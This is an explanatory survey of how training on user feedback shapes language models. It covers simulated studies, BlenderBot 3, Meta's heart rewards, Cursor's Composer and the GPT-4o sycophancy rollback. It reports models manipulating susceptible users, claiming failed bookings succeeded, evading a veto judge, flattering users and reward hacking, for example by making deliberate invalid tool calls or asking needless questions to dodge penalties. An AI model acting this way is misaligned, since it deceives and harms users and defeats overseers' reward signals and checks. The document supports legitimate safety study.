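*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies how training on user ratings changes a policy by simulating the deployment loop. A language model played each user and rated the policy's responses from 1 to 10. The researchers wanted occasional thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, but the simulated users were bad at giving feedback sparingly, so the researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

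The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already received safety training. The researchers trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes responses with a good label more likely and responses with a bad label less likely. Unlike training on comparisons, KTO doesn't need two responses to the same prompt. In each iteration, the researchers collected new conversations with the latest policy, labelled them and trained the policy on them once. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

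The four tasks drew on about 128,000 different opening situations.

| Task | Simulated user | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or reservation, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that users tried it much more often |
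| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the policy behaved acceptably in almost all cases, except for some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few iterations and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in three Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and in early experiments with a different training method.

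Williams and colleagues chose tasks in which they expected manipulation to earn higher ratings. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice task, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. They concede that this is unrealistic. Their experiment shows that a model trained on ratings can learn to manipulate users when they reward it for doing so, but it does not show how often users of a real product would reward manipulation.

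### Singling out a susceptible minority

In the therapy task, the researchers then mixed two kinds of users. "Gameable" users gave high ratings when the policy encouraged their harmful habits, while other users did not. Notes given to the policy described each gameable user as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and each of the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and behave properly with everyone else.

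The researchers tested a policy trained with 10% gameable users on two versions of a case about a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier. The policy told him to take a small dose to get through the week when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but urged him not to when they described him as willing to examine his addiction.

A made-up example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose all users rate honest advice 5, while gameable users rate encouragement 9 and other users rate it 2. If 2% of users are gameable, encouraging everyone gives an average rating of 2.14, but encouraging only the gameable users and giving the rest honest advice gives 5.08. Training favours this because it is slightly above the 5 for giving everyone honest advice, but a company watching its average rating would hardly notice the change. Training only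 on extreme ratings can strengthen the effect. If every conversation with a gameable user ranked in the top sixteenth, 2% of users would supply 32% of the positive examples.

The policy also learned to target gameable users when nothing described them as gullible. In further tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the researchers replaced the descriptions with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The policy learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned from the descriptions. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the policy could identify gameable users only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with others.

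Standard tests mostly did not detect the problem. Scores for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxic language often stayed about the same after training, even when all users were gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's.

The policy's written reasoning was also unreliable. In it, the policy almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although the researchers had not trained the policy on its reasoning. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and caution that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

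### Safety data and vetoes

The researchers first tried adding conventional safety examples to every iteration. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the policy's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which could make a harmful policy look safe.

They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In a fourth version, they trained on vetoed conversations as negative examples, which works much like a learned penalty. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was best overall.

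In the booking task, the veto stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The policy instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in bad weather. The judge could see the failed tool calls and was told that the user could not, but it still let many of these conversations through. The REALab agent had similarly changed its behaviour to evade a tampering penalty.

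The veto failed partly because it missed cases. In the therapy and politics tasks, however, it removed much of the harmful material, and the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. Filtering conversations one at a time may therefore fail to stop a gradual change in the policy, even if each decision looks reasonable.

### Later evidence on manipulation and its remedies

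Williams and colleagues did not run tests with real users because it would have been costly and might have been unethical. They point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating their answers. Those evaluators were not the models' users, so the models had no personal details to exploit.

The ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed support one assumption behind the simulation, that real users sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them. Their data don't show that training on approval caused those conversations. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for flattering users raised the same concern about a live product.

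Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. It sometimes gave a higher score to the response with greater disempowerment potential, so it did not reliably discourage such responses. Adding an ordinary reward model to users' ratings may therefore not be enough to prevent manipulation.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites newer methods that target deception more directly, by using rewards specific to deception or having models monitor themselves. The paper also covers persuasion that distorts or coerces without necessarily deceiving. A reward that only discouraged false statements could fail to penalize the booking policy that asked about the weather.

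### Silence and uneven reaction rates

Users' reactions can also mislead developers even without manipulation. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses two sources of bias in implicit feedback, meaning signals such as copies and clicks that companies collect without asking for a rating. First, a user who doesn't react to a response may still like it. Second, some kinds of responses attract more reactions than others, even when users like them equally.

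Suppose a company shows each of two response styles to 1,000 users, and each style satisfies 600 of them. Of the satisfied users, 10% react to the first style and 2% to the second. Dissatisfied users never react.

| | First style | Second style |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 600 | 600 |
| Reactions | 60 | 12 |
| Silent users | 940 | 988 |
| Satisfied users among the silent | 540 | 588 |
| Reactions divided by the reaction rate | 600 | 600 |

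If silence is counted as disapproval, the reward model estimates that the first style satisfies 6% of users and the second 1.2%. Training on these scores favours the first style, although neither is better. Dividing the number of reactions to each style by its reaction rate makes the two scores equal.

To estimate how many users were satisfied with each style, the company needs to know how often satisfied users react, which it can't work out from the reaction counts alone. Twelve reactions could come from 600 satisfied users who react 2% of the time or from 120 who react 10% of the time. If the company estimated the rate at 4%, it would conclude that 300 users were satisfied. It could measure the rates by asking a random sample of users, including those who didn't react, whether they were satisfied, provided that those who answer are representative.

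Rare reactions also make the corrected figures less precise. Chance would typically move the estimate by about 75 users for the first style and 170 for the second. If satisfied users never react to a style, no correction is possible.

### The ImplicitRM correction

For each response, Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability s that the user was satisfied and the probability t that the user would react if satisfied. Users fall into four groups, depending on whether they are satisfied and whether they are inclined to react. Only satisfied users who are inclined to react leave a visible signal, so the probability of a reaction is s · t.

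When a user stays silent, the method calculates the probability that the user was satisfied anyway:

P(satisfied | silent) = s(1 − t) / (1 − st)

For the first style in the example, this is 0.6 · 0.9 / 0.94, or 57%, which matches 540 of the 940 silent users. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels to train a reward model that predicts s and a second network that predicts t. It then recalculates the probabilities and repeats the training.

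The paper includes a proof that the training loss is correct on average if the group probabilities are correct. But the method calculates those probabilities from its own estimates of satisfaction and the reaction rate, and only the product of the two can be determined from the reactions. Satisfaction of 60% with a reaction rate of 2% predicts the same data as satisfaction of 12% with a rate of 10%. To tell these cases apart, developers still need outside evidence or an assumption about how reaction rates vary.

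Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets of rated responses, and simulated which good responses would attract a reaction. The next table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model's predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as disapproval | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best earlier method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
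| ImplicitRM, no satisfied users among the silent | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| ImplicitRM, reaction rates not learned | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Both parts of the correction helped. The advantage over counting silence as disapproval was greatest when reactions were rare. On UltraFeedback, the advantage was about 0.65 when 10% of good responses got a reaction and 0.10 when 90% did.

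The researchers also used the reward models to train policies. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter policy gave safe responses 92.6% of the time when trained with ImplicitRM and 83.8% when trained with a reward model that counted silence as disapproval. This training lasted only 20 steps, so the policy had little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model.

These experiments used simulated user reactions, not real clicks or copies. The chance of a reaction depended on whether the response was good, not on its style or subject. The results are therefore better evidence that ImplicitRM can handle responses that get no reaction than that it can correct for the difference between the two styles in the example. The method also assumes that every reaction shows approval, so it would count accidental clicks as approval.

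### Mouse movements and eye gaze

A company could record how users read responses instead of waiting for them to react. Chang and colleagues collected mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze from 59 paid workers who asked language models 1,336 questions about topics of their choice. In about half the tasks, workers compared two responses side by side and marked which they preferred. The researchers then trained a model to predict these choices.

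Reward models given only the text were about 55% accurate, little better than guessing. Adding data on reading behaviour raised accuracy to 60.7% with all the features and 64% with the 50 most useful ones. The researchers picked those 50 using all the data, including the test data, so the 60.7% figure is more trustworthy. Mouse data helped more than gaze data, especially for long responses, which people had to scroll through.

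Workers tended to prefer responses they spent longer on and read further into. But in real use, someone may read slowly because a response is confusing, or stop early because the first sentence answered the question. Scrolling also depends on the size of the text box, so an interface change could make an existing reward model inaccurate.

Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. They measured the improvement using another language model's scores on a scale of 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, and adding mouse data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data as well reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam estimates were noisy.

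This reward model needs the reader's mouse movements as input, so it can't score a response that nobody has read. Developers have to show new responses to users in every round of training. This keeps the evidence current, but developers can't automatically score thousands of new responses between rounds, as they usually would. The model also requires continuous tracking, and the researchers warn that companies might track users without their consent.

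### Feedback that the system has altered

Statistics can correct for which users react, but not for what the system has led them to believe. Suppose the second style in the earlier example tells all 1,000 users that their booking succeeded, when every booking failed. If 900 are satisfied and 2% of them react, the company receives 18 reactions. Dividing by 2% gives the correct number of satisfied users, 900, even though none of them has a booking. Surveying all 1,000 users at that moment would also find 900 satisfied.

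Reweighting can only give some recorded answers more influence than others, so it can't reconstruct what users would have said if they had known about the failure. Even if a few users discovered it and complained, the company would need to know that their complaints deserved more weight than the other users' praise. Learning from such ratings is riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because the policy can change which reward the evidence supports.

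A policy can also invalidate a correction that used to work. If it starts asking for a thumbs-up at the end of each response, the reaction rate among 600 satisfied users might rise from 2% to 4%. Dividing the 24 reactions by the old rate would give an estimate of 1,200 satisfied users out of 1,000. A new survey would fix this error, because users have become more willing to react but their opinions haven't changed.

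Correcting the false bookings requires evidence that doesn't depend on what the user believed at the time, such as the booking tool's error log. Feedback collected after users arrive at the hotel and find they have no room can also help. Neither would necessarily reveal the policy that talks people out of booking, since those users never arrive and may never learn that the tool had failed.

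## Reports from deployed products

Some companies have trained models on real users' reactions and published the results. One of the earliest projects is also among the easiest to check, because its researchers asked other people to judge the users' feedback and released the conversations.

### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how users could give each message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and could choose a reason for a thumbs-down, such as "off topic" or "rude". The researchers planned to retrain the model in large batches, not continuously.

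They expected some users to mislead the chatbot on purpose. In a benchmark where half the users were such "trolls", standard training produced an error rate of 31%. The best filter cut this to 12%. It checked for labels that disagreed with a model's predictions, considering each user's labels both individually and as a group. Such a filter relies on most users being right. If a chatbot fooled nearly everyone, the filter might discard the labels from the few users who noticed.

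*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 227,000 of the conversations. Around 30% of participants tried to provoke the chatbot or sent toxic messages. The researchers asked crowdworkers to judge samples of the chatbot's messages, with three voting on each message.

| User's reaction | Messages that crowdworkers judged good |
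|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Marked nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Marked inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Marked off topic | 38.4% |

A user's thumbs-up added little information, because crowdworkers approved of most messages anyway. Complaints were more informative, but crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with nearly half of the messages that users had marked inappropriate. The crowdworkers may also have been wrong, since they had not taken part in the conversations.

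A reward model trained on users' reactions correctly classified 80.7% of test messages as good or bad. One trained on about a quarter as many crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and one trained on both the labels and a filtered set of the reactions reached 89.2%. Paid annotators also labelled the test messages, which probably favoured the reward model trained on crowdworker labels.

Xu and colleagues used a reward model to label the chatbot's past messages, then trained the chatbot to produce more of the good ones and fewer of the bad ones. In a small version of the chatbot, this raised the share of responses that the reward model rated good from 83.3% to 90.4%. Labelling the retrained chatbot's own responses and training again raised it to 94.5%. These figures come from the same reward model that guided the training, but people also judged 94.4% of responses from the finished chatbot, BlenderBot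 3x, to be good, compared with 85.3% for the original.

In the most hostile conversations, the first round of retraining lowered the small chatbot's share of safe responses from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers tried training it to answer unsafe messages with a stock line that changed the subject. This raised the share of safe responses to 99.4% but lowered the share rated good to 39.7%, which suggests that the chatbot was also using the line in ordinary conversations. They then varied the wording and added negative examples in which the line appeared in a harmless conversation. The share of good responses rose back to 90.4%, and 99.6% of responses were safe.

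### Meta's training on heart reactions

Meta later trained on a much rarer signal, the heart that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. About one message in 1,000 receives one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose these "Love Reactions" partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later.

They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would receive a heart. Every response without a heart was a negative example, so the method treats a missing heart as disapproval. Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM to correct this assumption. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests. Nobody had directly trained those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation shows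 only that the reward model can predict the effect of ordinary updates. It doesn't show that the reward model stays accurate when a policy is trained on it.

The reward model gave low scores to some appropriate refusals and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, whose weights they fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model and randomly assigned users to them, with at least a million prompts for each version.

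| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, a 28% increase amounts to about 280 more per million prompts. The moderate version's gain is less certain because it only just passed the researchers' significance test (p = 0.034), which treats all prompts as independent even though one user can send many.

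Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. But they trained the helpfulness reward model on comparisons, so its scores have no fixed zero and percentage changes in them mean little. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time.

The extra goodbyes were a form of reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

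Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But in one of their examples comparing the moderate version with the baseline, the higher-scoring response to a greeting tells the user it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. They limited the problem by trying several weights, and they suggest that a future version could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

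Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual conversation, and responses became more cheerful. This fits the researchers' view that the reward model mainly captures positive tone.

### Cursor's live training

Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, trains on what programmers do with its models' work. It first did this with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

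0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion increases the expected reward of Cursor's model only when the probability that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor had to release new versions often because the training algorithm requires user reactions to suggestions from the current model, not an earlier one. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

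The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures refer to the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Programmers benefited mostly from seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

Cursor then applied live training to Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a programmer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described the process in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model and checks whether the new version has become worse at any tasks. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about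 five hours.

The short cycle keeps the training data close to the current policy's behaviour. Jackson and colleagues say training on older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the reward is so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

Live training supplements training in simulated coding sessions. A simulator can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well, but the programmer's behavior is much harder to reproduce. The regression tests include CursorBench, which the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as tasks from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. These tests give Cursor some evidence that does not depend on users' reactions.

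In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, live training increased the persistence of the model's edits in users' code by 2.28%. It reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and latency, the delay before a response, by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how certain the two smaller changes are.

### How Composer avoided negative rewards

Composer often calls tools, for example to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, which is a common way to clean up data. But Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no negative reward when the example was discarded.

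Suppose, for example, that a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If Composer makes a broken call instead, Cursor discards the example, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. Training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely, which raises the probability of other actions, including broken calls.

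Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the company found the problem.

In the second hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not receive a penalty for code it had not written. Programmers want these questions when an instruction is ambiguous, but the reward did not discourage asking them when the instruction was clear. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply.

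Cursor noticed this reward hack through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues attribute the hack to "a particular quirk" in the reward but do not explain the quirk or give the new formula.

In both cases, Composer could avoid a negative reward by not completing the task. A zero reward for inaction is harmful when the user wanted something done, but Tab's designers chose it deliberately so that the model would stay silent when a suggestion would probably be unwelcome.

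Clarifying questions can also raise a live metric without making Composer's edits any better. Suppose Composer edits code in 100 sessions. Programmers keep 90% of the edits in the 80 easy sessions and 40% in the 20 hard ones, so they keep 80% overall. If Composer asks a question instead of editing in every hard session, programmers keep 90% of the remaining edits, even though Composer has done less work. Jackson and colleagues do not report the editing rate in their A/B tests alongside the persistence figure, so readers can't rule out that this effect caused the 2.28% gain, though nothing indicates that it did.

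### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

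OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI initially thought that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

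OpenAI gave no numbers, so this example of how an added reward can have this effect uses invented ones. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward based on ratings gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

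With a 20% weight on the new reward, training still favours the candid answer, and developers might conclude that the new reward is harmless. At 50%, training favours flattery, although neither reward has changed. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness similarly dropped more at the higher weight on hearts.

OpenAI reviewed the update before releasing it. Its offline tests, which include tests of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its deployment tests specifically measured it.

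OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, despite its testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI's A/B tests, like the reward, count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly, it will score well on both.

OpenAI monitored the update for two days after the full release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Wolf and colleagues also found, in simulated experiments, that returning to an earlier policy was more reliable than continuing to train one that had gone wrong.

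OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, it had said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change would help less if the model had altered what users believe, because they might remain satisfied.

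OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The company says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Does a hack serve as a bug report?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want to finish their work, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

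Their claim assumes that the reward captures what users want, in which case there would be nothing to hack. Composer was not penalised for asking needless questions because the reward did not count the work it left undone. Cursor found the fault by monitoring the model's behaviour rather than from a drop in the reward.

A hack can still lead to a bug report if someone notices the harm and the developers learn of it from something other than the score the hack raised. Programming makes this easier, because a programmer who asks for an edit and gets a question knows that the work isn't done. But if Composer writes working code with a security hole, the programmer may keep it without complaint, in which case training reinforces the behaviour.

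GPT-4o's flattery was harder to detect from users' reactions because many users liked it, and their approval counted in the update's favour in the A/B test. After OpenAI released the update to everyone, user feedback was among the signals that led the company to recognize the problem within days.

This may work only for obvious faults. When Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' ratings, it learned to manipulate only the minority of users who were susceptible to manipulation, so few of the others would have had anything to complain about.

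Users gave 28% more hearts to the version of Meta's model that said goodbye too often, so the hearts also didn't reveal this reward hack. The researchers found it by reading the model's responses. In the BlenderBot data, by contrast, many users complained about messages that crowdworkers considered good. Developers who treat every complaint as evidence of a fault may train a model to avoid acceptable behaviour.

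Frequent updates let developers correct a known fault quickly, but a fault they haven't noticed can grow with each update. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognize the problem with GPT-4o. At one update every five hours, Cursor could release nine versions in that time, each trained on users' reactions to the previous one.

### From deployment faults to training signals

Cursor turned broken tool calls in live use into a training signal. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a similar practice in simulated training. The developers watch for new behaviors and occasionally add rewards to correct them. For instance, they saw Composer 2 begin to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal for everything instead of its other tools. They also penalize poor use of tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. These additions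 resemble the list of penalties in Dynalize, except that people decide what to add.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for faults in real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then to judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

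In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT assumed the macro should delete entire rows. It provided no way to recover them, and the user lost all their data. In another case, the assistant ended eight messages in a row by asking permission to continue instead of taking the obvious next step.

Users seemed unable to notice some of the faults, but the judges looked for them in conversations where the user's mood had worsened. This is a poor way to find flattery, because flattered users tend to become happier.

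In a separate test, more capable judges gave severity ratings closer to those of human experts. Sheahan states that OpenAI does not use sentiment as an optimization target. She proposes using the discovered faults to find gaps in the Model Spec and in research, and to guide safety work. She does not report converting them into rewards or penalties, so this is evidence about finding faults rather than training on them.

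### What outsiders can check

These accounts come from companies describing their own products. Cursor and Meta wrote about projects that had increased the measures they cared about, while OpenAI was explaining a failure the public had already seen. A company that tried live training and gave it up would have less reason to publish, so these cases don't show how often live training works.

The companies also lack an independent measure of the true reward. Cursor knows whether an edit stayed in the code, and Meta knows whether someone tapped a heart, but these signals don't establish whether the code was correct or the advice was good. Crowdworkers' judgments of BlenderBot's messages came closer to an independent check, and Meta released the data so that other researchers could repeat the check.

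Most companies keep users' conversations private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested public conversations as a partial substitute at OpenAI. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset that volunteers contributed to in 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models write a new final response to each. A judge then measured how often the responses showed each of 19 kinds of fault, and the researchers compared these rates with those in OpenAI's private data.

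The predictions were off by an average factor of 3.6, or 4.0 when the judge could not see the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see either. This is accurate enough to separate common faults from very rare ones. The method also revealed "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 Thinking superficially used its search tool as a calculator. This fault appeared at a similar rate in the public conversations and in actual use.

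Outsiders could use this method to look for faults that a company has not disclosed. But only OpenAI could check the predictions against its private data, and the judge was also an OpenAI model. For faults connected with tools and long tasks, such as false claims about completed work, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as for the other faults. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations, so it is of little use for checking claims about a product like Composer.
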